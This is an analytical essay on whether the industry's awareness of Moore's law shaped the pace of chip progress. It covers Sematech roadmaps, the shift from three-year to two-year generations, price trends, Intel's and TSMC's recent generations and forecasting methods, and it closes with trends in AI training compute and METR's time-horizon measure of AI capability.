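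Moore's 1965 forecast partly avoids this dilemma. He published it ten years ahead, but the industry apparently did not plan by it for most of that time. The forecast was nearly right, which is good evidence that rapid exponential growth in chips did not depend on awareness. It is weaker evidence that the growth was steady, because it shows only where the most complex chips stood in 1975, and in the first three of those ten years the chips on sale were well below the forecast line.

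## Did the pace change when the industry changed its target?

By the 1980s chipmakers were using Moore's law to plan, and they changed their target rate more than once. These changes offer another test. If awareness matters, progress should have become faster, slower or steadier after the target changed.

### How Moore and Intel used the law

The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore designed the law as a tool, which he used at Fairchild and then at Intel to push engineers towards new products and processes, sell chips and outcompete other firms. For example, a computer maker that expects memory to become much cheaper may design a machine around chips not yet on sale, which gives Intel a buyer in advance. Lécuyer argues that pursuing the law and skilfully managing the industry's roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

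Intel's success is weak evidence about the trend, because a tool can help one company beat its rivals without speeding up the whole industry. Another company might have made the same chips just as soon.

According to the economist Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, before there were roadmaps the other companies planned around Moore's law, a doubling roughly every 18 months, because they believed all their competitors would keep to that schedule. It was not necessarily the most profitable pace. If Flamm is right, a somewhat different pace could have lasted just as well, provided everyone expected it.

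### The 64-kilobit memory chip

What keeps an industry on schedule is hard to see until some firms fall behind. Most US makers of memory chips fell behind with the 64-kilobit generation, when they tried to introduce too many innovations at once. Japanese firms had stayed closer to their older designs and beat them to market by almost two years.

Mollick argues that this competition kept the whole generation of chips on schedule. Previously only a few companies could make a given chip. If most of them were late, the rest could not supply the market, and the generation slipped. By about 1980 a second group of companies was working on the same chip in a different way, and if the first group was late, the second had a chance to take its customers.

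Suppose the US firms and the Japanese firms each have a 30% chance of being late with a generation. If both groups use the same methods and run into the same problems, the generation will be late 30% of the time. If their problems are independent, both groups will be late only 9% of the time, so the generation will be late only 9% of the time. Competition of this kind makes progress steadier, and would do so even if nobody had heard of Moore's law.

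Expectations still played a part in Japan's success. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government contributed about $250 million, 40% of the cost, to a joint research programme for five electronics companies. The programme was meant to prepare them for chips with more than 100,000 components, several times as many as any chip then on sale, so its planners must have expected component counts to keep growing.

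Mollick also measured how regularly memory chips improved, using the density of 43 chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. On the best-fitting curve, density doubles about every 26 months. Mollick gives the growth as 31% a year, a continuous rate equal to about 36% a year compounded. The curve accounts for 76% of the variation between the chips.

That fit is fairly loose. If the chips were spread evenly between 1978 and 1995, and Mollick fitted the curve to the logarithm of density, a typical chip would be above or below the line by a factor of about 2.4, or nearly three years of progress. Some of this scatter is unavoidable, because memory chips improve in jumps from one generation to the next. But individual chips were still far from the trend even though the whole industry knew about Moore's law for most of this period.

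### What the roadmaps contained

By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world market for memory chips. In 1987 an advisory board to the US Defense Department warned that the decline of American chipmakers threatened national security. The government then agreed to pay half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of US chip companies with a budget of $200 million a year.

Sematech's early workshops led to a series of increasingly ambitious plans. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by William Spencer and Thomas Seidel, recounts the history of these plans. Spencer ran Sematech from 1992 and Seidel led one of the roadmap's working groups, so they know the process well but were also judging their own work.

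In April 1991 nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government met to consider a plan called MicroTech 2000. They asked whether the US industry could get about one generation ahead of existing forecasts by 2000. People in the industry generally felt that the technology could move faster, but questioned whether the extra speed would pay.

Moore then chaired the trade association committee behind the first 15-year roadmap. In November 1992 about 200 participants met in Texas for three days, in 11 working groups on subjects such as lithography, chip design and packaging. They drew up targets for every chip generation until 2007. The generation due in 1998, for example, was to have lines 0.25 micrometres wide and memory chips that held 256 megabits.

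The planners also set a budget. Processing a square centimetre of wafer cost $4.00 in 1992 and was supposed to cost $3.80 in 1998. They allotted 35% of the cost to lithography and 25% to etching and the layers of metal wiring. A maker of lithography machines could use these figures to work out how fine a pattern its next machine had to print, by what year, and roughly how much the machine could add to the cost of a chip.

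Companies used the roadmap to plan development and investment, and the US government used it to help set research priorities. The 1992 planners also concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and the next year Sematech's board ordered new work in those areas. The shared plan clearly changed what people did, but this doesn't show how much later the chips would have come without it.

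Almost 300 people worked on the next roadmap, in 1994. They assumed that the number of components on a chip would continue to follow Moore's law, quadrupling every three years, for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the planners could not agree on when or how the trend would slow, so they kept the old rate as the default.

Paolo Gargini, who chaired the international roadmap, wrote in *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier* that new manufacturing steps took so long to develop that companies needed a more systematic approach to planning so far ahead. The international roadmap replaced the US one in the late 1990s and had sponsors from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated new manufacturing methods in such detail. Competition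 authorities might normally have objected to this coordination, but a US law gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust cases.

Schaller (2001) summarizes doctoral research on the roadmap in *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* and treats the roadmap as one important part of a broader industrial arrangement with technological, economic and institutional roots. This makes the roadmap's separate effect hard to isolate. The best opportunity to isolate it came in the mid-1990s, when the pace of new generations changed.

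### From three-year to two-year generations

For decades a new chip generation had arrived about every three years. In 1992, under Spencer, Sematech set an explicit goal of cutting the interval to two years. The table compares two of the industry's plans with what followed.

| Line width (micrometres) | MicroTech 2000 plan of 1991 | Roadmap of 1994 | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
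| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.12–0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The industry kept to the roadmap at first. The National Research Council's *Engines of Progress* (1997) reports that most leading manufacturers were using a 0.35-micrometre process in 1995. The next generation came a year early, and in 1997 the planners adopted two-year intervals for later generations.

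Flamm concludes that the roadmap process appears to have changed the pace of innovation. The evidence supports this, because Sematech set its goal several years before the pace changed, and the pace changed by the amount it had aimed for. Flamm was not a detached observer, having helped shape US policy on Sematech as a Defense Department official. Still, Flamm accepts that stronger global competition also contributed.

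But the published roadmap cannot have set the pace directly. In 1994 it still showed three-year intervals, and companies moved faster than that. Over the following decade, planners repeatedly projected a return to three-year generations a few years ahead, and some people in the industry called for one because the faster cycle was hurting profits. Two-year generations were still arriving when Flamm wrote.

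Companies would beat an official schedule out of fear of rivals rather than a need to coordinate with partners. Flamm compares the industry to a treadmill because a company gains no advantage by slowing down if its rivals do too, and may lose heavily if they keep going.

Moore explained the change similarly. According to The Technium, he recalled that once the industry "fully recognized" that it was on a three-year cycle, companies moved to two years to get slightly ahead of their competitors. "We changed the slope," Moore said. In this account, awareness made the trend steeper because each company knew what pace it had to beat.

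Other causes also contributed. Demand for personal computers surged in the mid-1990s, which gave chipmakers more money and more reason to hurry. Lithography also proved easier than planners had feared. In 1987 and 1988, Sematech's experts had considered using X-rays to print 0.35-micrometre lines. Manufacturers eventually managed with a type of ultraviolet light they were already using, although they did not settle on it until 1994. This avoided a change of technology that could have caused a long delay.

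The MicroTech 2000 plan is perhaps the best evidence that the old pace was partly a habit. Its dates for each of the last three generations in the table were only one year too early, while the 1994 roadmap's were up to three years too late. Engineers in 1991 had therefore judged correctly that the technology allowed faster progress than the industry was making. They could not tell whether companies would pay for it, and companies did so only because of some mixture of rivalry, demand and Sematech's new goal.

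### What the faster generations were worth

A simple calculation in Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, shows how the length of a generation affects cost. Each generation halves the area of a component. If it costs the same as before to process a given area of silicon, the cost of a component also halves. With a new generation every three years, the annual fall in cost is

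1 − (1/2)^(1/3) ≈ 21%

With a new generation every two years, it is

1 − (1/2)^(1/2) ≈ 29%

Actual prices changed far more than this. The table gives the annual fall in quality-adjusted prices. The first two rows are Flamm's estimates, and the other two come from the economists Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms.

| Period | Memory chips | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 40% | 38% |
| 1985–1994 | 20% | 27% |
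| Early 1990s to end of 1995 | 12% | 47% |
| End of 1995 to late 1990s | 64% | 62% |

Shorter generations should have added about 8 percentage points to the annual fall in prices, but the fall for memory chips increased by 52 points. Memory prices had also fallen by about 40% a year between 1975 and 1985, when generations still took three years. Flamm describes the following decade as exceptional because of trade disputes, government intervention and, towards its end, the boom in personal computers. If these kept memory prices unusually high, part of the sharp fall after 1995 was a return to normal.

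Even diodes and similar single-component products started getting cheaper after 1995. In Flamm's 2009 figures, their prices rose by 4% a year from 1991 to 1995, then fell by 9% a year from 1995 to 1999. Finer lines do little to reduce the cost of a product with only one component, so something else must have affected the whole market, such as stronger competition or weaker demand.

For microprocessors, Flamm attributes about half of the price fall in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and a sixth to a third of that half to the shorter generations. The change in pace therefore explains 8% to 17% of the total. Flamm warns that this leaves out some benefits of smaller transistors, such as higher speed. Better designs explain part of the other half. Lower profit margins, which Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel think were important, could also explain part of it.

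Faster generations did not make the number of components on a memory chip grow faster. Under the old schedule, capacity quadrupled with each generation, but finer lines only halved the area of each component. Chips would have had to double in size each time if designers had not also packed the components more tightly. Even so, the 1992 planners expected the area of memory chips to grow about 1.5-fold per generation, from 132 square millimetres to 1,000 by 2007. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 1994 roadmap predicted 70-nanometre lines and 64-gigabit memory chips by 2010.

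The industry beat the first of these predictions and badly missed the second. Intel was selling processors from its 65-nanometre process by early 2006. But Samsung, the largest maker of memory chips, did not announce a 32-gigabit chip until 2023, 13 years after the target date, and that chip had only half the target capacity. The same companies had read both predictions. Finer lines make almost every chip cheaper, so the companies had good reason to hurry. They had less reason to make a giant memory chip, because it would have had a poor yield and customers who needed more memory could buy several smaller chips. Publishing a target seems to have had little effect where companies could not profit from meeting it.

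### IBM's target for disk drives

In the disk drive industry, by comparison, one company, IBM, set the target. For 35 years it increased the density of data on its disks by about 25% a year, a pace that protected its profits. In the early 1980s new competitors began to sell smaller drives. Their disks held less data per square inch than IBM's, but were improving much faster.

IBM responded in about 1990 by raising its goal for disk density growth to 60% a year, which shortened the doubling time from about three years to 18 months. Competitors then spent more on research, IBM did the same, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling every year. Mark Kryder of Seagate guessed that an industry could double the growth rate of disk density for less than twice the research budget.

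IBM raised its target after its rivals had begun to progress faster, so the new target cannot have started the acceleration. But if newcomers could improve so much faster, IBM's managers had probably slowed progress for many years by setting the old target at a pace they thought suitable. However, the technology changed at the same time. IBM introduced more sensitive types of disk-reading head in about 1990 and in 1997, and each let engineers pack data more tightly. The company may have raised its target because it knew the new heads were coming.

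The fast growth did not last. In 2005, Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reported that density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion. The Computer History Museum's *2015* gives a density of 1 trillion for that year. This tenfold increase over ten years is 26% a year, almost exactly the rate that IBM had once considered comfortable.

Kryder's law, the trend in disk storage density, slowed just after it became famous. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014) defined the law as a doubling of density in less than two years, and warned that businesses relying on ever cheaper storage were likely to be disappointed. Disk makers and their customers knew what the law predicted, and many of them would have profited if it had held. By then only three companies made disk drives, so weaker competition may have contributed to the slowdown along with technical difficulty.

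### Intel's 10-nanometre delay

Intel had a similar disappointment with processors. It introduced a 22-nanometre generation in 2012 and a 14-nanometre one in 2014, and planned a 10-nanometre one for 2016. (By this time the names no longer matched the size of any part of the chip.) Intel did not ship 10-nanometre processors in large numbers until 2019.

No company was more committed to Moore's law than Intel, and that commitment may have made matters worse. Intel tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into a given area, instead of the usual doubling per generation. Machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography were not ready, so it had to print the finest layers in several steps, and too many of the chips were defective. US makers of 64-kilobit memory had made much the same mistake almost 40 years earlier by attempting too many innovations at once.

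In 2018, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of chips nearly as dense as those Intel had planned, and Intel's customers started to move to companies that used TSMC's chips. Intel missed a schedule it had helped create, but the industry as a whole stayed much closer to it because TSMC had taken a different technical route.

In 2021 Intel announced an even more demanding target of five generations in four years. The first was an improved version of its 10-nanometre process under a new name. Intel cancelled the products it had planned to make with the fourth, and used the fifth for mass production in late 2025. The company sped up with the help of extreme ultraviolet machines and heavy spending, but counting generations by name made its progress look greater than the gains in density.

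### The present pace

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. It began mass production of its 5-nanometre generation in 2020, 3-nanometre in late 2022 and 2-nanometre in late 2025. The interval between generations has grown to about three years, and each generation brings a smaller improvement than earlier ones did.

By TSMC's figures, a typical chip became about 30% denser with the main version of the 3-nanometre process and another 15% denser with the 2-nanometre one. Density therefore rose about 50% in five and a half years, whereas doubling every two years would have increased it nearly sevenfold. Circuits that do calculations have improved more than this average, but the memory cells built into processors barely shrank in the 3-nanometre generation. TSMC's next process, scheduled for late 2026, offers a further gain of only 7% to 10%.

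Companies can still increase the number of transistors in a product by joining several pieces of silicon in one package. This keeps some transistor counts close to the old trend, but it does not make each transistor cheaper the way shrinking did.

The cost of a transistor depends on a race between density and the cost of processing silicon. For decades processing costs per unit of area hardly rose. Lithography machines became 100 times as expensive in 35 years, but they also became 100 times as fast, as Mack reported in IEEE Spectrum. In the decade before 2015, however, the cost of a given area of silicon rose by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. The cost per transistor therefore changed each year by a factor of

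1.10 × 0.75 ≈ 0.83

or a fall of about 17%. Mack warned that 2015 might turn out to be the year when this fall ended.

With a 15% gain in density, a transistor becomes cheaper only if the cost of a processed wafer rises by less than 15%. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press estimates in 2025 put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer between 10% and 50% above that of a 3-nanometre one. At the low end, a transistor would be about 4% cheaper, and at the high end about 30% more expensive. Prices include TSMC's profit, which is high because demand for its chips is strong, so its costs have probably risen less than the higher estimates suggest.

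Knowledge of Moore's law has not prevented this slowdown. TSMC, like IBM in disk drives, may have so few serious rivals that it can move more slowly. But its customers would pay well for denser chips, and memory cells that hardly shrink are a sign of real technical difficulty. Weak competition better explains why a company delays an improvement than why a new, more expensive process brings so little improvement.

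### Did the end of the roadmap cause the slowdown?

The international roadmap ended in 2016. *Looking to the Future* describes that year's report as the last one planned, with a broader roadmap for devices and whole systems to replace it. If the old roadmap's shared schedule had been sustaining the trend, progress should have slowed after it ended.

The industry's technical problems began before the roadmap ended. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, while the roadmap was in full use. Extreme ultraviolet lithography had missed its original date of 2004 by more than a decade. In July 2015 Intel's chief executive told investors that the interval between the company's technology generations had grown from two years to about two and a half. The end of the roadmap cannot have caused any of these problems, and they probably made a detailed common schedule less useful.

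The number of companies making the most advanced chips had also fallen, from around 20 in the early 2000s to only four still trying by 2016. A few large companies can coordinate with a supplier directly. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung all bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company developing extreme ultraviolet machines, and helped pay for its research. They did not need a public forecast to know what ASML was working on or when it hoped to finish.

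The loss of the roadmap could still have harmed smaller suppliers, which had no such access. But if this were an important cause of the slowdown, we would expect finished machines to have sat idle for lack of suitable materials, or new factories for lack of tools. Intel's main problem was with manufacturing steps it had chosen itself before the roadmap ended.

The final report also contained a forecast that shrinking transistors would no longer make economic sense after about 2021. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all introduced denser processes after that date.

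## What each answer implies for forecasting hardware

For much of the history of Moore's law, a forecaster could do well without knowing what caused the trend. In 1988, forecasters who credited shared belief, physics or growing markets could all have predicted that component counts would keep doubling about every two years, because companies trusted the trend, transistors were far larger than any physical limit, and chip sales were growing fast. The explanations lead to different forecasts only when one of these conditions changes.

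The table gives the forecast that would follow if each explanation were the whole story.

| What changes | Shared belief | The technology itself | Markets and research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies stop trusting each other's schedules | Progress slows | No change | No change while budgets keep growing |
| Shrinking becomes much harder | Companies spend more to stay on schedule, until they can't | Progress slows | Progress slows unless research effort grows faster |
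| Sales stop growing | No change until companies can't afford the schedule | No change | Progress slows |

If progress depends on belief in the trend, forecasters should watch whether chipmakers, toolmakers and customers are planning for the same dates and paying for generations several years away. Public statements are a poor guide. When Intel (2021) published dates for its next generations, its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, promised to pursue Moore's law "until the periodic table is exhausted". Intel was due to increase production of its 20A generation in 2024, but it cancelled the products it had planned to make with it. An early order for a lithography machine is better evidence of confidence, because the buyer loses money if the schedule slips.

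Someone who attributes the trend to the technology would watch the distance to the next physical limit. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel K. Moore reports that Paolo Gargini, who led the international roadmap, expected lithography to reach its limit around 2029. After that, chipmakers could increase density only by stacking transistors in layers. According to Gargini, the roadmap's successor projects that stacking will extend Moore's law from 2025 to at least 2040. Doubling every two years for 15 years would multiply density by about 180, so a chip would need about 180 layers of transistors if the whole increase came from stacking. Each layer needs its own processing, so stacking will probably reduce the cost of a transistor much less than shrinking did.

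Someone who credits markets should watch total output and research effort, which can change long before engineers reach a physical limit.

### Forecasting from the past record alone

It is also possible to forecast without choosing an explanation. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

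Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change in y per year (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and n is a random shock that differs from year to year.

A random walk and a straight line on a logarithmic chart give different forecasts after a bad year. Suppose a shortage leaves the cost of memory 20% above its usual line. A forecaster who trusts the line expects the cost to return to it. In a random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and expects it to stay 20% above the old line.

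An industry that worked harder whenever it fell behind schedule would tend to return to its trend line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods, which suggests that most technologies do not catch up after falling behind. But most of the technologies they studied had no well-known schedule like Moore's law, so the result may not apply to chips.

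They tested the method by hindcasting, which means using only earlier data to forecast events that have already happened. For each technology they took six consecutive years of costs, calculated the average yearly change, extended it into later years and compared the results with actual costs. They collected data on 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement. For the other 53, which included memory chips, disk drives, milk and many chemicals, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years.

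In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error of a forecast is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used. The term τ comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate of progress, a mistake that matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

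| Years ahead | τ + τ²/m with m = 5 | τ + τ²/m with m = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 30 | 16 |
| 20 | 100 | 45 |

With m = 5, a typical error after 20 years is about nine times as large as after one year, because the square root of (100 ÷ 1.2) is about 9. The actual errors grew at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as this simple version implies. Each year's progress tended to resemble the previous year's, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had less data for such long periods.

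The test was somewhat lenient because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it had improved enough to include. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would later stall.

The method assumes that whatever has made costs fall will continue at about the same average strength, but it assumes nothing about what the cause is. The measured errors include the effects of sudden changes of trend in some of the 53 technologies, but the method can't predict when such a change will come.

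Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar panels from 2013, when it was $0.82 per watt. Their formula gives a middle estimate of about $0.25 for 2025, with a 95% chance of a price between about $0.05 and $1.27. Chinese manufacturers actually charged roughly $0.10, or about $0.07 in 2013 money, which fell within the forecast range only because the range was so wide.

In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year. A forecaster who applied this rate and its estimated variability in 2005 would have predicted a 150-fold fall by 2015, with a 95% chance of a fall between about 15-fold and 1,500-fold. Chris Mack's figures for silicon costs and transistor size in IEEE Spectrum imply a fall of only six- or sevenfold over that decade. The comparison is rough because the two sources may not measure cost in the same way, but the gap is large. A forecaster who followed the physics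 would have known in 2005 that voltages had almost stopped falling, and would have had a reason to expect the trend to change.

### When output stops growing as fast

A forecaster can also use Wright's law, which extends the trend using cumulative production instead of the date. The two methods gave similar forecasts for most of the 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, because cumulative production smooths out booms and slumps and so rose almost steadily over time.

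The choice matters when growth changes. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, and that cumulative output grows by 40% a year. After ten years it has grown 28.9-fold, which is 4.85 doublings, and cost is

0.8^4.85 ≈ 0.34

of its starting value. If cumulative output grows by only 20% a year, it grows 6.2-fold in ten years, or 2.63 doublings, and cost is

0.8^2.63 ≈ 0.56

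A forecaster who had watched the faster growth and extended the trend by date would still predict 0.34. The actual cost would be about 64% higher and would take more than 18 years to fall to 0.34.

A slump in sales takes time to have its full effect because cumulative output slows only gradually. If annual output growth dropped suddenly from 40% to 20%, cost after ten years would be about 0.48. The effect would also be smaller if some of the improvement came with time regardless of production. If half of it did, roughly the share Lafond and colleagues estimated for wartime industry, cumulative growth of 20% a year would bring the cost to about 0.43.

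Transistor costs would be more sensitive to a slowdown in production than this example suggests. In the data for the 51 technologies, cumulative output of transistors grew by about 79% a year, and cost fell 45% with each doubling of that output. If that relationship held while growth dropped to 30% a year, the annual fall in cost would shrink from about 39% to 20%. But if research caused the fall, and companies kept paying for research during a slump, extending the cost trend by date would give a better forecast.

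### When a forecast becomes a target

A weather forecaster who correctly predicts rain for ten years has shown skill, because the forecasts don't affect the rain. But if a chip company predicts that density will double in two years and then hires engineers until it does, the forecast's accuracy shows only that the company could reach its goal. It is not independent evidence that the forecaster understood the technology.

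Moore's inside knowledge also makes the match less impressive. Mollick reports that Moore put the advantage of being inside the industry at "a year or two". When Moore predicted a slower pace in 1975, he knew which memory chips were in development and how little space their designs would waste.

A target can make a trend look more sustainable than it is. If companies spend more each time progress becomes harder, progress stays close to the trend line, and a forecast based on past errors has a narrow range. That range would be too narrow if the companies were about to run out of money to keep up. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much effort each doubling takes. The 18-fold rise in chip research since the early 1970s was a sign that progress was getting harder, which the steady trend line did not show.

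Companies and commentators can also keep a forecast true by changing what it measures. Mollick writes that Moore's law began as a claim about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, became a rule about memory density by the early 1980s, and later covered processor speed as well. The doubling time was also treated loosely. Moore expected about two years in 1975, and the 26 months that Mollick measured for memory chips was close enough to count as a success.

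The names of chip generations no longer match physical dimensions. Until the mid-1990s, a name such as "350-nanometre" referred to the length of a transistor's gate and half the spacing of the metal wires, which were about the same. Chipmakers then began shrinking the gate faster than everything else, so the 130-nanometre generation had 70-nanometre gates. By 2011, the gap had reversed, and Intel's 22-nanometre generation had 26-nanometre gates and a wire half-spacing of 40 nanometres. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*, 7-nanometre transistors have gates 15 nanometres long.

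Intel acknowledges that the numbers in process names stopped matching physical sizes many years ago, though the industry kept making them smaller. In 2021 it renamed a version of its 10-nanometre process "Intel 7" (TechPowerUp, *Intel Rebadges 10nm Enhanced SuperFin Node as "Intel 7"*, 2021). If the numbers were still lengths, going from 10 to 7 would double the density, but Intel promised only 10% to 15% more performance for the same power. TechPowerUp saw the new name as an attempt to claim parity with competitors. It may also have made comparison fairer, since TSMC's 7-nanometre chips were about as dense as Intel's 10-nanometre ones.

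Anyone who forecasts density from the names of chip generations will be badly wrong. If the names were actual lengths, TSMC's move from 5 nanometres to 2 would mean a sixfold rise in density, but by the company's own figures density rose by about 50%.

The names may also discourage people from entering the field. Samuel Moore describes a group of prominent chip researchers who met in Berkeley in 2019 because they thought their field was losing its appeal to the best students. They blamed this partly on names whose numbers seemed to be approaching zero, and proposed a measure based on the density of transistors, memory and connections, which would rise without limit. If they were right, a misleading label could slow progress by making it look nearly over. However, they seem to have relied on their own impressions, and students had other reasons to choose software.

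### Whether a target can hold progress back

Engineers who aim at one measure may neglect everything else. Friedman and Hanbicki call Moore's law an "intellectual tyranny". They object that it counts transistors but leaves out energy use and the connections between components, which increasingly limit what a computer can do. They also think it discourages research on entirely different kinds of machine.

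This is plausible, but they support it mainly by argument and don't identify an invention that the industry rejected because of Moore's law. The roadmaps sometimes broadened research. In 1992, for example, the planners drew attention to design, testing and packaging. Still, the roadmap's planners eventually decided that its approach was too narrow. In a paper quoted by Semiconductor Digest, they wrote that it could not capture the industry's whole evolution, as products such as smartphones and data centres created new requirements.

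There is better evidence that a target can be too slow. The three-year chip generations before the mid-1990s and IBM's long-held target for disk drives were probably slower than the technology allowed. These cases count against the computer scientist Calvin Lin's argument, in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*, that somebody would have gone faster than Moore's law if it had been possible.

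### Predictions that Moore's law would end

Forecasts that progress is about to stop can also influence it. The best-documented case concerns optical lithography, which prints circuits with light. Experts have confidently predicted its end since 1977. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, reconstructed their reasoning, which began with a standard formula for the smallest feature that a machine can print:

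k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens, the light-sensitive coating and the manufacturing process. Experts thought that the shortest practical wavelength was about 0.24 micrometres, that the aperture could not usefully exceed 0.167 and that k was about 1. These values give a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

The formula was correct, but the values for aperture and k reflected the equipment and factories of the time. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon learned to make much larger lenses. These had seemed unusable because a larger lens keeps the image sharp over a smaller depth, but chipmakers learned to position their wafers more precisely. Better coatings and process control reduced k to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With aperture and k both at 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of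 the original.

By the time Henderson wrote, experts had lowered their estimate of optical lithography's limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again, as chipmakers were still using optical lithography two decades later, at about the 14-nanometre generation, according to SemiWiki.

These predictions affected investment. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on lithography with X-rays, whose much shorter wavelength was expected to allow finer patterns. Pease recalls that several chipmakers spent many millions of dollars on X-ray and electron-beam programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and that neither method displaced optical lithography.

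Henderson points out that a belief in limits can be self-fulfilling if it leads companies to stop improving the old technology. That did not happen with optical lithography, because enough lens makers and chipmakers kept working on it. The companies that funded alternatives were also preparing for circuits to keep shrinking, but doubted that optical lithography could keep up. Their pessimism shifted money to other methods, which may have provided a useful backup in case optical lithography failed.

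Predictions that Moore's law as a whole would end have also come too early. In 1996 the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson and his father argued against the view that billion-dollar factories signaled approaching limits. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, Hutcheson notes that factories now cost about ten times as much, and puts his own record on Moore's law at 38 to 0.

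Hutcheson himself counts the failed predictions of the end of Moore's law, and the count depends on what he treats as an end. For example, someone who predicted in 2000 that clock speeds would soon stop rising would have been right. A long run of failed predictions is also weak evidence that the next one will fail, because even if Moore's law ended tomorrow, every earlier prediction of its end would still have been wrong.

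The disagreement continues partly because people are measuring different things. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* records that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered the law dead in September 2022, while Intel's Gelsinger disagreed. Both had commercial reasons, because Nvidia was selling more expensive chips and Intel wanted customers to trust its manufacturing plans. Since then the cost of a transistor seems to have fallen little, if at all, as Huang would have expected. But companies have kept putting more transistors into a single package, which supports Gelsinger.

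## Trends in AI that their makers already know

AI developers watch the trends in their field at least as closely as chipmakers watched Moore's law, and they have known about most of them almost from the start. AI therefore lacks the long early period of ignorance that, for chips, can be compared with later years. Evidence about whether awareness affects a trend has to come instead from whether companies used the trend to set budgets, release dates or goals, and from times when progress departed from it.

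### Chips and training compute

The price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every 1.7 years since 2023, but most of that gain came in a single jump with Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia used to introduce a new design about every two years, but in 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised one every year and named the generations up to 2027. Memory makers and data-centre builders can plan around this schedule. But there is no public evidence that Nvidia also aims for a fixed yearly gain in computation per dollar.

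Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, for the largest models, it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown at a similar rate. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts that growth at 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or a doubling about every five months.

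OpenAI's GPT models followed a steeper pattern. Each generation used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 in 2025 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why the pattern was hard to continue. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for three months. With chips three times as good, a run 100 times as large would have needed about 800,000, and OpenAI had around 500,000 for all its work. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, or about 4.6-fold a year if the increase comes every three years.

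OpenAI's staff and customers all knew the pattern, but OpenAI stopped following it when it became too expensive and cheaper ways to improve a model appeared. Anthropic has also limited its training compute. It trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 on fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 to continue the pattern.

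Total spending has kept rising. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. Budgets this large show that companies are confident more computation will pay off, but not that anyone chose the amount to keep a growth rate constant.

### Measures of what models can do

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record which tasks a model completes. They then fit a curve of the form

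P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 33% of tasks twice as long. METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, an example from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. That is how long a person would take, not how long the model works.

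Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several leading models.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

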